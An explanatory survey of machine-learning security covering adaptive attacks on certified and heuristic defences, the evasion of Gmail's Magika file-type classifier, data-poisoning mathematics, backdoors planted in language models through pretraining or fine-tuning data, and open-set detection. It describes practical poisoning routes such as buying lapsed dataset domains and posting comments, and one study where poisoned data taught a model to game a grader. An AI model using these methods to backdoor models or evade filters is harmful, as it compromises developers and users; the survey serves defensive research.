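Randomised smoothing scales to larger models. It classifies many noisy copies of an input, takes a vote, and calculates from the result how far the input could be altered without changing the winning class. Because the copies are only a sample, the guarantee holds with high probability, not with certainty. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that the guaranteed distance is typically smaller than changes people cannot see, and that the method takes a lot of computation.

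Every such proof covers only the changes that the defender chose. Moving a picture one pixel sideways makes no difference to a person, but at a sharp edge it can turn a black pixel white. A proof for changes of up to 0.003 per pixel does not cover such a shift, and *Making Machine Learning Robust Against Adversarial Inputs* points out that a defender cannot anticipate every harmless-looking change an attacker might invent. The proof also covers only inputs close to one particular input. A developer can run the verifier again on each new picture, but this shows only that nearby pictures get the same label, which may be wrong.

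A guarantee has the advantage of being easy to refute. As Jung and Szyller note, one counterexample within the guaranteed distance is enough, whereas a model with a reported robust accuracy of 70% can fail on any particular picture without contradicting that figure.

### Defences against attackers who do not adapt

A developer who tests a defence only on existing attacks is again assuming stationarity. An adaptive attack, designed against that particular defence, is a better test.

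Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to one of a few levels before classifying the picture. A tiny change to a pixel usually has no effect on the rounded value, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and the standard attack has no direction to follow. The damaging changes still exist, and an attacker can find them by leaving out the rounding, or using a substitute for it, when calculating the gradient.

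Many published defences had this weakness, which researchers call obfuscated gradients. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* describes the main re-evaluations. Carlini and Wagner showed that adaptive attacks could evade ten methods for detecting adversarial examples. Athalye and colleagues then examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. They found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients and got past all seven. A later group broke thirteen more defences from 2018 to 2020.

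Researchers responded with stronger standard tests, above all AutoAttack, a collection of varied attacks that runs without adjustment. But even a strong fixed test has the same limitation. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) studies a defence that gives each class a "dummy" partner. Training steers altered pictures of cats towards the label "dummy cat", which the system reports as "cat". AutoAttack is designed to push the score for "cat" below some other score, but the easiest score to raise is often the one for "dummy cat", which leaves the final answer correct.

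Yu and colleagues wrote an attack that lowers both scores together. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, it reduced the defence's measured robust accuracy from 58.61% to 29.52%. A 100-step version of the attack lowered it to 32.01%, whereas AutoAttack had used 4,900 steps. Another version of the defence fell from 50.18% to 39.83%. The paper that introduced dummy classes in 2024 presented them as a way to break the trade-off between accuracy and robustness, and the lower figures weaken that claim considerably.

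Estimates of DiffPure's robust accuracy have fallen from the 71.29% its designers reported to 51.13% in a later evaluation and 45.83% in *ADBM* (2024), which used a more thorough attack. Defences that need less computation may retain even less accuracy. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested JPEG compression as protection for the images that AI agents process. On 60 pages, accuracy under attack was 40.0% when the attacker did not know about the compression and 8.3% when the attacker did.

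The problem extends beyond image classifiers. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) reports that simple adaptations to attacks recovered substantially more private information against most of the privacy defences it examined. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) bypassed 12 defences for language models, with success rates above 90% for most of them, although the original evaluations of most of these defences had found rates near zero.

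Some protection can survive an adaptive attack. *Backdoor as Probe* (2026) tested its defence, which detects and corrects altered pictures, against an attack designed to avoid the detector as well as fool the model. Robust accuracy dropped from 39.6% to 27.2%, compared with 0.3% for the undefended model. Putting more weight on avoiding the detector made the attack less effective, and accuracy rose to 34.7%. Even an adaptive attack can therefore make a defence look stronger than it is if the attack is poorly tuned, and someone else may still find a more effective one.

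It is reasonable to assume that attackers know how a defence works, because designs leak and companies sometimes publish them. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) describes a filter that screened documents retrieved by a language model and failed against an attacker who had read its specification. Since the nineteenth century, cryptographers have assumed that the enemy knows a system's design and have relied only on a secret key, which is easier to protect and replace than the design. Google used this approach to repair a malware filter in Gmail.

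### A malware filter in production

*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) studies how Gmail checks attachments. The most thorough scanners are too slow and expensive to run on every file, so Gmail works in stages. A quick scan checks for known malware. Software then identifies the file's type and sends the file to a specialised scanner, such as one for PDFs. Part of this sorting depends on a neural network called Magika, which identified ordinary files more accurately than the older rules did. Its developers had not designed it to resist attacks and had said so publicly. If Magika misclassifies a malicious PDF as another type of file, the PDF goes to the wrong scanner, and the attacker doesn't have to evade the PDF scanner.

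Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of a file: 512 each from the beginning, middle and end. Google had published the model, and Gmail was using the same parameters, so the researchers had white-box access. They used the gradient to find the most promising bytes, tried replacements, kept the best one and repeated. On 1,130 files of 113 types, changing 5 bytes fooled Magika about 90% of the time.

Many of those changes would have broken the files, so the researchers restricted themselves to bytes that can change without affecting how a file works, such as those in PDF comments. With this restriction, they needed to change 13 bytes for a 90% success rate in seven common formats.

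They also tested the whole of Gmail with one malicious PDF, with permission from the Gmail team. They chose a file that popular antivirus scanners missed, altered it to get past Magika and the older sorting tools, and removed ".pdf" from its name, because Gmail otherwise appeared to send it straight to the PDF scanner. Gmail delivered it to their second account, and a computer running Ubuntu opened it as a PDF. The test shows the attack can work from end to end, but the 90% figure applies only to Magika. Some recipients would be unable or unwilling to open a file with no extension.

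Retraining Magika and keeping the new version private cut the success rate of attacks developed on one substitute model from 90% to 35% when the attacker changed 10 bytes. But an attacker could regain most of the lost success rate by training several substitutes and looking for changes that fooled all of them. Reading the bytes from secret positions in the file also failed, because attacks developed on large groups of substitutes succeeded more than 90% of the time. Adversarial training gave some protection but made Magika less accurate on ordinary files.

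Google adopted a defence that scrambles a file's bytes before they reach the network. It applies one round of AES, a standard encryption method, to each block of 16 bytes using a secret key, and the network learns to recognise file types from the scrambled version. An attacker without the key cannot easily predict how a small change to the file will alter the network's input. One round had little effect on accuracy and added less than a microsecond per file, but further rounds reduced accuracy significantly.

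Nasr and colleagues tested this repair against an attacker who knew the method and trained 512 substitute models with other keys. Changing 50 bytes fooled the repaired model only 20% of the time. Someone who obtained the key and the model could still attack the model directly, and someone who could send enough test files might not need either. The byte counts also understate what an attacker can do, since a thousand altered bytes in a hidden comment are no more noticeable than fifty. Even random changes can fool the repaired model if there are enough of them.

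## When outsiders supply the training data

A poisoning attack changes the model itself through its training data, whereas the attack on Gmail changed only a file that the model read. Whether a large amount of clean data outweighs what an attacker adds depends on what the attacker wants the model to do.

### From planted data to changed behaviour

Poisoned data reach a model by the same route as other data. Someone publishes a web page or sends an email, the developer collects it, filters remove what looks useless, and training adjusts the model's parameters to lower its loss on the rest. The attacker usually controls only the first step, so they must choose material that will pass the filters and change the parameters in the way they want.

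Some attackers want to lower accuracy across the board, as in the 2008 attack that made a spam filter unusable with 1% of its training messages. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, explain how it worked. The attacker sends emails containing an entire dictionary. The user correctly marks them as spam, and the filter, SpamBayes, learns that ordinary words are signs of spam. With the same 1% share, in inboxes of about 1,000 messages, the results were:

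| Words in the attacker's emails | Legitimate mail classified correctly |
|---|---|
| No attack | 97% |
| An English dictionary | 66% |
| 90,000 common words from online discussions | 47% |
| Every word the filter might meet | 4.6% |

A backdoor is much harder to notice than an attack that makes half a user's mail go missing, because the model produces the attacker's chosen output only when the input contains a trigger, such as an odd phrase or a white patch in the corner of a picture. The attacker plants the backdoor by adding training examples that pair the trigger with that output. The developer's held-out test data do not contain the trigger, so accuracy on those data hardly changes.

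*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) solves a simple mathematical model of a backdoor attack. The attacker adds a trigger to a small share π of the examples in one class and relabels them as the other class. The change in accuracy on clean inputs shrinks at least as fast as π², so halving the poisoned share cuts the change to about a quarter or less. A developer who checks only accuracy on clean inputs will therefore miss a small backdoor.

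### A detector that retrains on what it accepts

In 2006, Barreno and colleagues calculated how much data an attacker would need to mislead a very simple network intrusion detector that keeps retraining.

The detector represents each network event as a point whose coordinates are the event's measurements. It draws a sphere of fixed radius R around the mean of its training points, accepts events inside the sphere as normal and rejects those outside. It then adds the accepted events to its training set and recomputes the mean. The attacker wants the detector to accept an intrusion that lies outside the sphere. Submitting the intrusion directly does not move the sphere, because the detector does not train on events it rejects. The attacker instead submits acceptable events at the edge of the sphere, on the line from its centre to the intrusion, so that retraining moves the sphere towards the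 intrusion.

If the training set has n points, a new point at distance R moves the mean by R/(n + 1), because it counts for one part in n + 1. Suppose the detector starts with N legitimate points and retrains after every attack point. After M attack points, the centre has moved by

D = 1/(N + 1) + 1/(N + 2) + … + 1/(N + M)

radii. This sum is less than the area under the curve 1/x between N and N + M, which is ln((N + M)/N). So D is less than ln(1 + M/N), and rearranging gives the bound

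M ≥ N(e^D − 1).

For a detector that starts with 1,000 points, this means:

| Desired shift | Attack points needed, at least about | Attacker's share of all the data by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1 radius | 1,718 | 63% |
| 2 radii | 6,389 | 86% |
| 3 radii | 19,086 | 95% |

The cost grows exponentially because each attack point stays in the training set and makes the mean harder to move.

If all 1,718 points arrive before the detector retrains, they move the centre by only 1,718/2,718, or 0.63 radii, and no single batch can move it a full radius. Frequent retraining is the best remedy against spammers who add innocent words, but it also reduces the number of points needed for this kind of poisoning.

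Most of the model's assumptions favour the attacker, who knows the algorithm, the features and the current centre, and can produce an event at any point in space. After the start, only attack points arrive. A real attacker would have fewer advantages and need more points. But the detector never discards old data, which favours the defender.

The absence of new legitimate data matters a great deal. Barreno and colleagues mention adding such data to the model but do not work out its effect. In a rough model, suppose that a share p of the new points are attacks and the rest lie exactly at the original centre. When the sphere has moved D radii, each attack point pulls it forward with strength 1 and each legitimate point pulls it back with strength D. The forces balance at D = p/(1 − p). An attacker who supplies 10% of the new data can never move the sphere by more than about 0.11 radii. One who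 supplies over half can move it by more than one radius. Beyond that distance, the detector rejects the legitimate points and trains on attack data alone. Real data would be more spread out and the change less sudden, but in this setting a steady supply of clean data limits how far a minority of bad data can move the sphere.

### The Kearns and Li limit

Kearns and Li proved in 1993 that a learner can in general keep its error rate below e, whatever the attacker does, only if the attacker controls less than e/(1 + e) of the training data. That limit is 9.1% of the data for an error rate of 10%, and 0.99% for an error rate of 1%.

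A small example shows where the formula comes from. Suppose two rules for classifying mail agree on everything except newsletters, which make up 10% of messages. Ten honest training examples will include, on average, one newsletter with the correct label. If the attacker adds one newsletter with the opposite label, the learner has equal evidence for both rules. Whichever it picks, it may misclassify every newsletter, an error rate of 10%. The attacker supplied 1 example in 11, or 0.1/1.1 of the data.

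The Kearns and Li limit applies to a learner that learns only from the examples, so outside knowledge about newsletters could help. The limit also concerns average error, and a trigger phrase that almost never occurs in ordinary text adds almost nothing to that error, even if the model misbehaves every time the phrase appears. An attacker who corrupts a share of the examples far below the limit can therefore still plant a backdoor.

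### Getting poison into web-scale datasets

For a model trained on much of the public web, even 0.1% of the data is an enormous amount. For years, most research on poisoning assumed that the attacker could alter the dataset. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) examined whether an attacker could realistically do so.

Many image datasets were only lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloaded the pictures separately. Some of the addresses were on domains whose registration had lapsed, so anyone could buy those domains and serve different pictures to everyone who downloaded the dataset afterwards. For $60, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two widely used datasets with hundreds of millions of images. Researchers studying this attack bought some domains to count downloads but did not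 poison anything. In a private simulation, they replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of LAION-400M, and the resulting model misclassified a chosen picture as intended 60% of the time. They checked two datasets for signs that someone had already used the method and found none.

Text from strangers also has to get through the developer's processing. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) simulated this for public comment sections. Of the web pages sampled, 3.4% had comments. The software that extracts text kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of the pages with those comments passed the filters that select training text. Together, these rates imply that about 0.13% of the pages an attacker tried would end up as poisoned training documents. Getting 250 such documents into the training set would therefore mean trying about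 190,000 pages, which the researchers consider feasible with automated posting. The same approach failed for advertisements because their content did not appear in the extracted text.

### Number of documents or share of the data

Researchers used to describe poisoning attacks by the percentage of the training data the attacker controlled. Larger language models train on more text, so an attacker who needed a fixed percentage would have to supply more documents, and the largest models would be the hardest to poison.

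Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested poisoning attacks by training 72 language models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The standard amount of training text was 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, though some of the smaller models got half or twice as much. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each model's training text. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random tokens. If the attack worked, the model would produce gibberish after the trigger phrase and write normally otherwise.

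The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents and worked with 250 at every model size tested. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter one, which saw over 20 times as much clean text. When an existing model was fine-tuned to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger, increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 also made little difference to the attack's success.

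This differs from the sphere, where each legitimate point moves the centre back. A likely reason is that clean documents do not contain the trigger, so they give the model no evidence about what should follow it.

Seddik and Seddik offer a partial explanation. In their model, a learner with fixed features is easier to protect than one that forms its own, as modern networks do. As the poisoned share π of the data shrinks, the trigger strength an attacker needs grows as 1/√π for fixed features but only as 1/π^(1/4) for learned ones. With 20 times as much clean data and the same amount of poison, the trigger would need to be 4.5 times as strong in the first case and 2.1 times as strong in the second. Clean data still offer some protection in this theory, so it does not fully explain why an attack would need only a constant number of poisoned documents.

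In most other experiments, the number of poisoned examples also matters, but the number needed varies. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 attempts to fine-tune a backdoor into an AI agent's use of tools. None succeeded with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, however large their share of the training data, and success became common at about 1,000. *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* concludes that, for a different attack, the share matters rather than the number, because 2,000 poisoned examples with 3,000 clean ones worked as well as 4,000 with 6,000. That comparison alone does not settle the matter, since 2,000 may already have been more than enough.

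Attackers may also need fewer poisoned examples to compromise larger models because these models learn more from each example. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* covers 24 language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and reports that the larger ones were significantly more susceptible to poisoned fine-tuning data.

### Whether later training removes a backdoor

Developers turn a raw language model into an assistant by training it further on selected data, a stage called post-training. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would persist through post-training, but they found that more training on clean web text slowly weakened one of the backdoors.

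Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining text, put the models through clean post-training and tested whether the finished agents would run an attacker's command. They counted an attack as successful if at least one of 32 attempts at the same request produced the command. When the trigger was ordinary text that could appear in a user's request, the success rate rose with model size, from 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters to 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary tasks.

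This attack used about 500,000 poisoned documents, far more than 250. When the researchers cut the number to 2,500, the attack's success rate in the 4-billion-parameter model fell from 20.0% to 1.4% with a rare string of characters as the trigger. They tested only one model at the lower level, and the number of poisoned documents and their share of the training data both fell, so the result does not show which one mattered. It still suggests that some kinds of backdoor need more than 250 documents. Producing gibberish is probably easier for a model to learn, and to retain through post-training, than running a particular command.

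Graf and colleagues found the opposite relation to size. They poisoned models to favour one company over a competitor, without using a trigger. After clean fine-tuning, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect, while one with 709 million kept less than 15%. The lack of a trigger may explain the different result, since ordinary fine-tuning data can affect how a model talks about companies in general but will rarely include an attacker's trigger. This is a guess, because the models in the studies also differed in size and post-training.

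### When clean data strengthen the poison

Experiments so far suggest that clean data may fail to dilute a backdoor. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that clean data can also make a backdoor work.

In their main experiment, the researchers told the language model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German words. The researchers then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on the lists, because earlier work had shown that a model can pick up traits from another copy's output even when the output looks unrelated to those traits. The copy never answered in German. But when the researchers added 100,000 lists written for other users without the German instruction to the training data, it answered in German for 72.0% of prompts that mentioned Michael and for none of the others.

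The extra training time did not cause this. Training for as many steps on the poisoned lists alone still produced no German, and training on 20 times as many poisoned lists without clean ones gave at most 4.0%. With the total fixed at 30,000 lists, the backdoor was strongest when 30% were poisoned and absent when all of them were.

This probably happens because the poisoned examples are ambiguous. Each contains both a number task and the name Michael, so training can link German to either. Linking it to the task takes a smaller change to the model and doesn't affect ordinary questions, which don't involve lists of numbers. The clean lists contain the same task without the German influence, so the name becomes the better explanation for the German.

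Clarke and colleagues express this in a simple regression model. The fraction of the trait that appears when an ordinary question contains the trigger is

L = 1 / (1 + c/P + c/(a + qK)),

where P is the number of poisoned examples, K is the number of clean ones, and q measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent the resistance to linking the trait to the task and to the trigger. With the researchers' illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, and with 5,000 poisoned examples, L is 3% without clean data. Adding 5,000 closely matching clean examples raises it to 63%, and adding 100,000 raises it to 76%. If the clean examples are unrelated, q is 0 and L stays at 3%.

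The effect also appeared without any copying between models. The researchers took a small network that could already classify handwritten digits and fine-tuned it on data in which some digits had a white patch and the wrong label, "7". The network then classified 9.8% of patched digits as 7 when tested on kinds of digit that had never been poisoned. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled digits without the patch raised this to 60.5%. In another test, the poisoned data contained examples of gaming a grading system, paired with an instruction to do so. Adding clean examples raised the rate of harmful or otherwise misaligned answers under that instruction from 6.7% to 15.7%, but the rate changed little under an ordinary instruction.

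The experiments covered only fine-tuning of small models, so the effect may not occur when a large model learns from the whole web. The effect also requires clean data that resemble the poisoned data. When general instructions replaced all the clean number lists, the German answers disappeared. Even similar clean data began to weaken the backdoor once poisoned examples became so rare that many training steps included none.

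Clean data can also help the attacker by keeping a backdoor hidden. According to *SilentCall*, a model trained with too little benign data in the mix misbehaves even without the trigger, which makes it easy to catch. An attacker who poisons a small part of a large, well-run dataset doesn't need to add benign data, because the rest of the dataset already supplies it.

### What filtering costs

Developers who cannot rely on clean data to neutralise poisoned examples can try to remove those examples. In 2010, Barreno and colleagues tested a filter that trains a classifier with and without each new example and rejects the example if including it causes substantially more errors on a set of known messages. The filter caught every dictionary email but also rejected about 3% of harmless messages. When there was no attack, using it lowered accuracy on legitimate mail from 97% to 95% and raised accuracy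 on spam from 80% to 87%, apparently because it removed some harmless training messages that had made spam harder to classify.

The filter had two larger drawbacks. It made training take about 100 times as long, though the researchers had not tried to speed it up. They also warned that the filter might reject examples of a new kind of spam, which would slow down learning just when the user needed it.

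The filter did much worse against an attacker who wanted to block one particular message and filled the poisoned emails with words likely to appear in it. Even when the attacker guessed every word, the filter removed only 25% of the attack emails, because they did little harm to the other messages in the test. A backdoor should be able to get past the filter for the same reason. Clarke and colleagues found that their poisoned examples had little or no effect until they were combined with clean ones, which they point out is a further problem for any method that examines data in isolation.

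Filters for web text discard much more. In Graf and colleagues' simulation, 7.2% of pages with ordinary comments passed, compared with 5.5% of pages with poisoned ones. The developers designed these filters to select good prose, so the loss of pages is not due to security alone. But the filters hardly distinguished poisoned comments from ordinary ones, and making them strict enough to exclude the poison would also remove most of the remaining ordinary comments.

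A dataset's publisher can prevent later substitutions by including a cryptographic hash of each picture, a short code that changes if the file changes at all. Six of the ten datasets that Carlini and colleagues first studied adopted such checks. But websites often resize or re-encode pictures for innocent reasons, which also changes the hash. By August 2022, about 183 million of the roughly 400 million pictures in LAION-400M had changed noticeably since the dataset's release, and the researchers found nothing malicious in the sample they examined. A strict check would have rejected nearly half the dataset. It would also have accepted any picture that was already poisoned when the publisher computed its hash.

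### Adapting to data and resisting it

A designer can limit how much any data may change the model instead of removing suspicious data. The usual method is regularisation, which adds a penalty to the training loss for rules that are complicated or that the designer considers unlikely. A larger penalty makes the learner rely more on the designer's prior beliefs and less on the examples. Barreno and colleagues noted in 2006 that this makes the learner harder to mislead but also reduces the influence of legitimate data.

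The sphere shows how direct this trade-off can be. If the designer trusts the initial 1,000 points and gives each ten times the weight of a new one, N becomes 10,000, and an attacker needs at least 17,183 points to shift the detector by one radius, up from 1,718. But the same formula applies to honest data. If a company installs new software and its normal traffic changes, the detector will need at least 17,183 accepted events to move that far, and it will raise false alarms until it catches up.

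A designer can make the detector adapt faster by having it discard some of its past data. If it always keeps 1,000 points and discards one at random whenever it accepts another, each attack point moves the centre by an average of 1/1,000 of a radius, however long the attack has lasted. A shift of three radii then takes about 3,000 attack points, compared with at least 19,086 if the detector keeps every point. The right number of points to keep depends on how quickly legitimate traffic changes, which the designer may have good records of, and on how much data an attacker could supply, which the designer usually has to guess.

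## When inputs belong to no known class

The intrusion detector that Barreno and colleagues analysed can reject an event because it lies too far from the training data. An ordinary classifier assigns every input to one of the classes it was trained on. If a developer trains one on pictures of cats and dogs and a user submits a picture of a raccoon, the output will be "cat" or "dog". This design assumes that the data contain a fixed set of classes and that no others exist, which Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, calls the closed-set assumption. It is one part of the closed-environment assumption, and it can fail without any attacker.

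### Confidence on unfamiliar inputs

A neural network classifier first computes a raw score z for each class. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities:

probability of class k = exp(zₖ) / [exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z_K)],

where K is the number of classes. The probabilities always add up to 1, which leaves nothing for "none of these".

Softmax also discards the overall strength of the evidence. Suppose a clear photograph of a dog gets raw scores of 12 for "dog" and 7 for "cat", while the raccoon gets 2 and −3. The gap is 5 in both cases, so softmax gives "dog" a probability of 99.3% for both pictures. That figure means only that "dog" is much more likely than "cat" if the picture shows one or the other.

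Raw scores can also be high far from the training data. A linear classifier divides the space of possible inputs with a flat boundary, and its score grows with distance from that boundary. If typical dogs score 5, an odd input four times as far from the boundary on the same side scores 20, and the classifier gives it a probability of about 0.999999998 of being a dog.

Rejecting inputs with low confidence helps only some of the time. Valdenegro-Toro trained a network on handwritten digits and showed it pictures of clothing. A randomly chosen garment got a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen digit 97% of the time, but some garments got very low uncertainty and some malformed digits got high uncertainty. *Learning and the Unknown* (2019) makes the general point that a learning system is not necessarily uncertain about unknown inputs.

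### Open-set recognition

In *Toward Open Set Recognition*, Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues (2013) gave the first formal definition of open-set recognition, in which inputs in use can come from classes absent in training and the system must be able to answer "unknown". Earlier researchers had given classifiers a reject option, but it was meant for doubtful inputs near the border between two known classes. An input from an unknown class may be far from any such border, as a raccoon may be for a classifier trained on cats and dogs.

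An "other" class filled with miscellaneous pictures would be incomplete, because nobody can collect examples of everything that is not a cat or a dog. Scheirer and colleagues quote an earlier remark that "each negative example is negative in its own way". Valdenegro-Toro reports that detectors trained on samples of unfamiliar data tend to do well on the datasets those samples came from and fail on others.

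The 2013 definition relies instead on something the designer does know, which is where the training examples lie. Open space is the region far from all of them, where there is no good basis for assigning a label. For a system that recognises dogs, the open-space risk is

R_O = (volume of open space labelled "dog") / (total volume labelled "dog").

The designer then looks for the classifier that minimises

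R_O + λ × R_E,

where R_E is the error on the training data and λ sets how much that error counts. Ordinary training minimises only R_E. Both terms would be small for a classifier that accepted nothing but tiny regions around its training pictures, so the designer still has to restrict the family of candidates to get one that recognises new dogs.

A linear classifier does badly by this measure. Suppose all the training data lie within a distance of 1 from a central point, the boundary passes through that point, and inputs can lie up to 10 away. With two features per input, 99% of the area labelled "dog" is open space. With ten features, all but one part in ten billion of the region is open space. Scheirer and colleagues reduced the risk by adding a second, parallel boundary on the far side of the dog examples, so that only the slab between the two counts as "dog". They then moved both boundaries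 to balance the two kinds of risk. The slab's share of the space shrinks toward zero as the space grows, but the slab still extends sideways without limit, so some very distant inputs are still labelled "dog".

Bendale and Boult applied open set recognition to neural networks in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (2016). Their method, OpenMax, uses the activations in the network's second-to-last layer to estimate the probability that an input belongs to an unknown class. They proved that OpenMax bounds open-space risk and found that it greatly reduced obvious errors.

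### Detectors in 2026

Most current detectors leave the trained classifier unchanged and compute a separate score for how unfamiliar an input is, which researchers often call out-of-distribution detection. One common score, the energy, is −log[exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)], which keeps the information that softmax discards. In the example above, the dog has an energy of about −12 and the raccoon about −2, so a threshold between those values would separate them. Other detectors measure how far the network's internal representation of an input is from those of the training data, or check whether the prediction changes when the picture is flipped or cropped.

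How well detectors work depends mostly on how different the unknown inputs are from the known classes. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) tested 21 detectors on a strong image classifier with 1,000 classes, setting each threshold to accept 95% of valid pictures. The best detector for each dataset wrongly accepted 1.2% of the unknown pictures in a plant dataset and 16.9% of those in NINCO, a collection whose makers had checked it for pictures of known classes.

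The best detector accepted 65.0% of the pictures in the researchers' own dataset. They built it from 655 pictures in the standard test data for the 1,000 classes that turned out to belong to none of them, such as a fish called a Denison barb that someone had labelled an electric ray. Over half show a close relative of the class in the original label. Human labellers had once accepted these pictures as members of known classes, so the 65% applies to hard cases and not to unknown inputs in general. A classifier with 6.7 billion parameters, over 20 times as many, accepted only slightly fewer, at 64.4%.

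The same researchers tested models that match pictures to words. Such a model can compare a picture with the names of the known classes and with a list of other names, and reject it if one of the other names fits better. When a language model supplied the names of classes closely related to each known class, the best system still accepted about 51% of the unknown pictures. When the researchers supplied the correct names of the unknown classes, it accepted 6.0%. The model could therefore tell most of these pictures apart from the known classes, but only when given the names of the unknown classes, which nobody has in practice.

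### Setting the rejection threshold

A designer who has no examples of unknown inputs can still set a threshold using known ones. *Open-Set Plankton Recognition* (2025) sets a separate threshold for each class, chosen so that most known samples of the class would pass. The designer then knows roughly how many valid inputs the system will reject, but not how many unknown ones it will catch.

To see how the two are related, suppose a detector's unfamiliarity scores follow a bell curve for valid inputs and another of the same width for unknown inputs, centred two standard deviations higher. This is a fairly good detector, which ranks a random unknown input above a random valid one 92% of the time. The possible thresholds include:

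| Threshold | Valid inputs rejected | Unknown inputs caught |
|---|---|---|
| Very lenient | 1% | 37% |
| Lenient | 5% | 64% |
| Strict | 16% | 84% |
| Very strict | 36% | 95% |

In real detectors, the trade-off between catching unknown inputs and accepting known ones can be much worse. *Residual Community Prototypes Under-Reject Held-Out Malware Families in FCG-MFD* (2026) tested whether a malware classifier could detect programs from families absent from its training data. With a threshold set on known samples, the system rejected about 5% of known programs and caught only 4.48% of unknown ones, no better than rejecting programs at random. To catch 95% of the unknown programs, it would have had to reject 91.60% of the known ones.

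In all five malware tests, adding a group of features made the system better at classifying the known programs it accepted. But it also increased the share of known programs that the system would have to reject to catch 95% of the unknown ones. A change can improve classification and harm rejection because classification depends on which known family is nearest, while rejection depends on how far away that family is.

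A better score can relax the trade-off. The method in *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns* (Chen, Xiao and Fang, 2026) accepts an input only if there is enough evidence for the predicted class specifically, instead of applying one cut-off to a general score. On three image datasets, it substantially reduced confident acceptance of unknown inputs while rejecting the same share of known ones.

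The threshold matters even more for a system that keeps learning, because the inputs it accepts can affect its later decisions. *A Closer Look at In-Distribution vs. Out-of-Distribution Accuracy* (Li and Shelhamer, 2026) examined methods that update a classifier on the inputs it receives in use. The methods had difficulty classifying known classes accurately while also rejecting unknown ones, and they kept only some of the unknown inputs out of their updates.

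### Looking for novel attacks

In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked why network operators rarely used machine learning to detect intrusions, although researchers had studied the idea extensively. They answered that machine learning is much better at finding activity similar to its training data than at finding something new. A spam filter is trained on many examples of both spam and legitimate mail, and only has to determine which a new message resembles more. A detector for novel attacks has only examples of normal traffic and must treat everything else as suspicious. This works only if the training data cover nearly all normal traffic, which varies enormously.

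An event that a detector correctly flags as unusual may not be an attack. A new backup program can look as strange as an intruder copying files, and an analyst has to work out which it is. Sommer and Paxson therefore advised researchers to define the threat precisely and keep a detector's task narrow. They thought machine learning was better suited to finding variations of known attacks than to finding new kinds of attack.

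In the experiment with class names, errors fell from about 51% to 6% once the unknown classes were on the list. This supports their argument, although the experiment used pictures. The argument is weaker where normal behaviour is simple, as on a factory network that carries the same few commands every day. But the general problem remains open. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report from a workshop of researchers funded by the US National Science Foundation and others, identifies a pressing need for safety guarantees that extend to threats unseen in training.

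The rarity of attacks creates a further problem, which would remain even if a detector were very accurate. Suppose one event in 10,000 is an attack, and a detector catches 99% of attacks and raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless events. Out of a million events:

- 100 are attacks, and the detector catches 99 of them.
- 999,900 are harmless, and the detector raises an alarm on 9,999 of them.

Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms, about 1%, are real. An analyst who needs ten minutes per alarm would spend nearly 17 hours on false alarms for each attack found. Catching the one remaining attack would hardly change this, because almost all the alarms come from harmless events. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.01%.

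The designer could reduce false alarms by making the threshold more lenient, but would then miss more attacks. With the bell-curve detector from the table, a threshold that flags 0.01% of harmless events catches only about 4% of attacks. In a million events, that is about 4 real alarms and 100 false ones. A detector for rare events therefore needs an extremely low false-alarm rate, and a test with equal numbers of normal and unusual inputs can make an unusable detector look excellent.

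### Unfamiliar inputs that look familiar

So far the unknown inputs have not depended on the detector. Open-space risk weights all regions far from the training data equally, which is reasonable when nobody is choosing the inputs, but an attacker will look for the places where the detector fails. In the base-rate example, the 99% detection rate is an average over the attacks in some test. If attackers learn to disguise half of their attacks completely, the detector catches about 50 instead of 99 but still raises 9,999 false alarms, and the share of alarms that are real drops to 0.5%.

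An attacker can disguise a picture from an unknown class with the same gradient search that produces adversarial examples, using it to lower the picture's unfamiliarity score instead of changing its label. An attacker can also make valid inputs look unfamiliar, so that the system rejects legitimate users.

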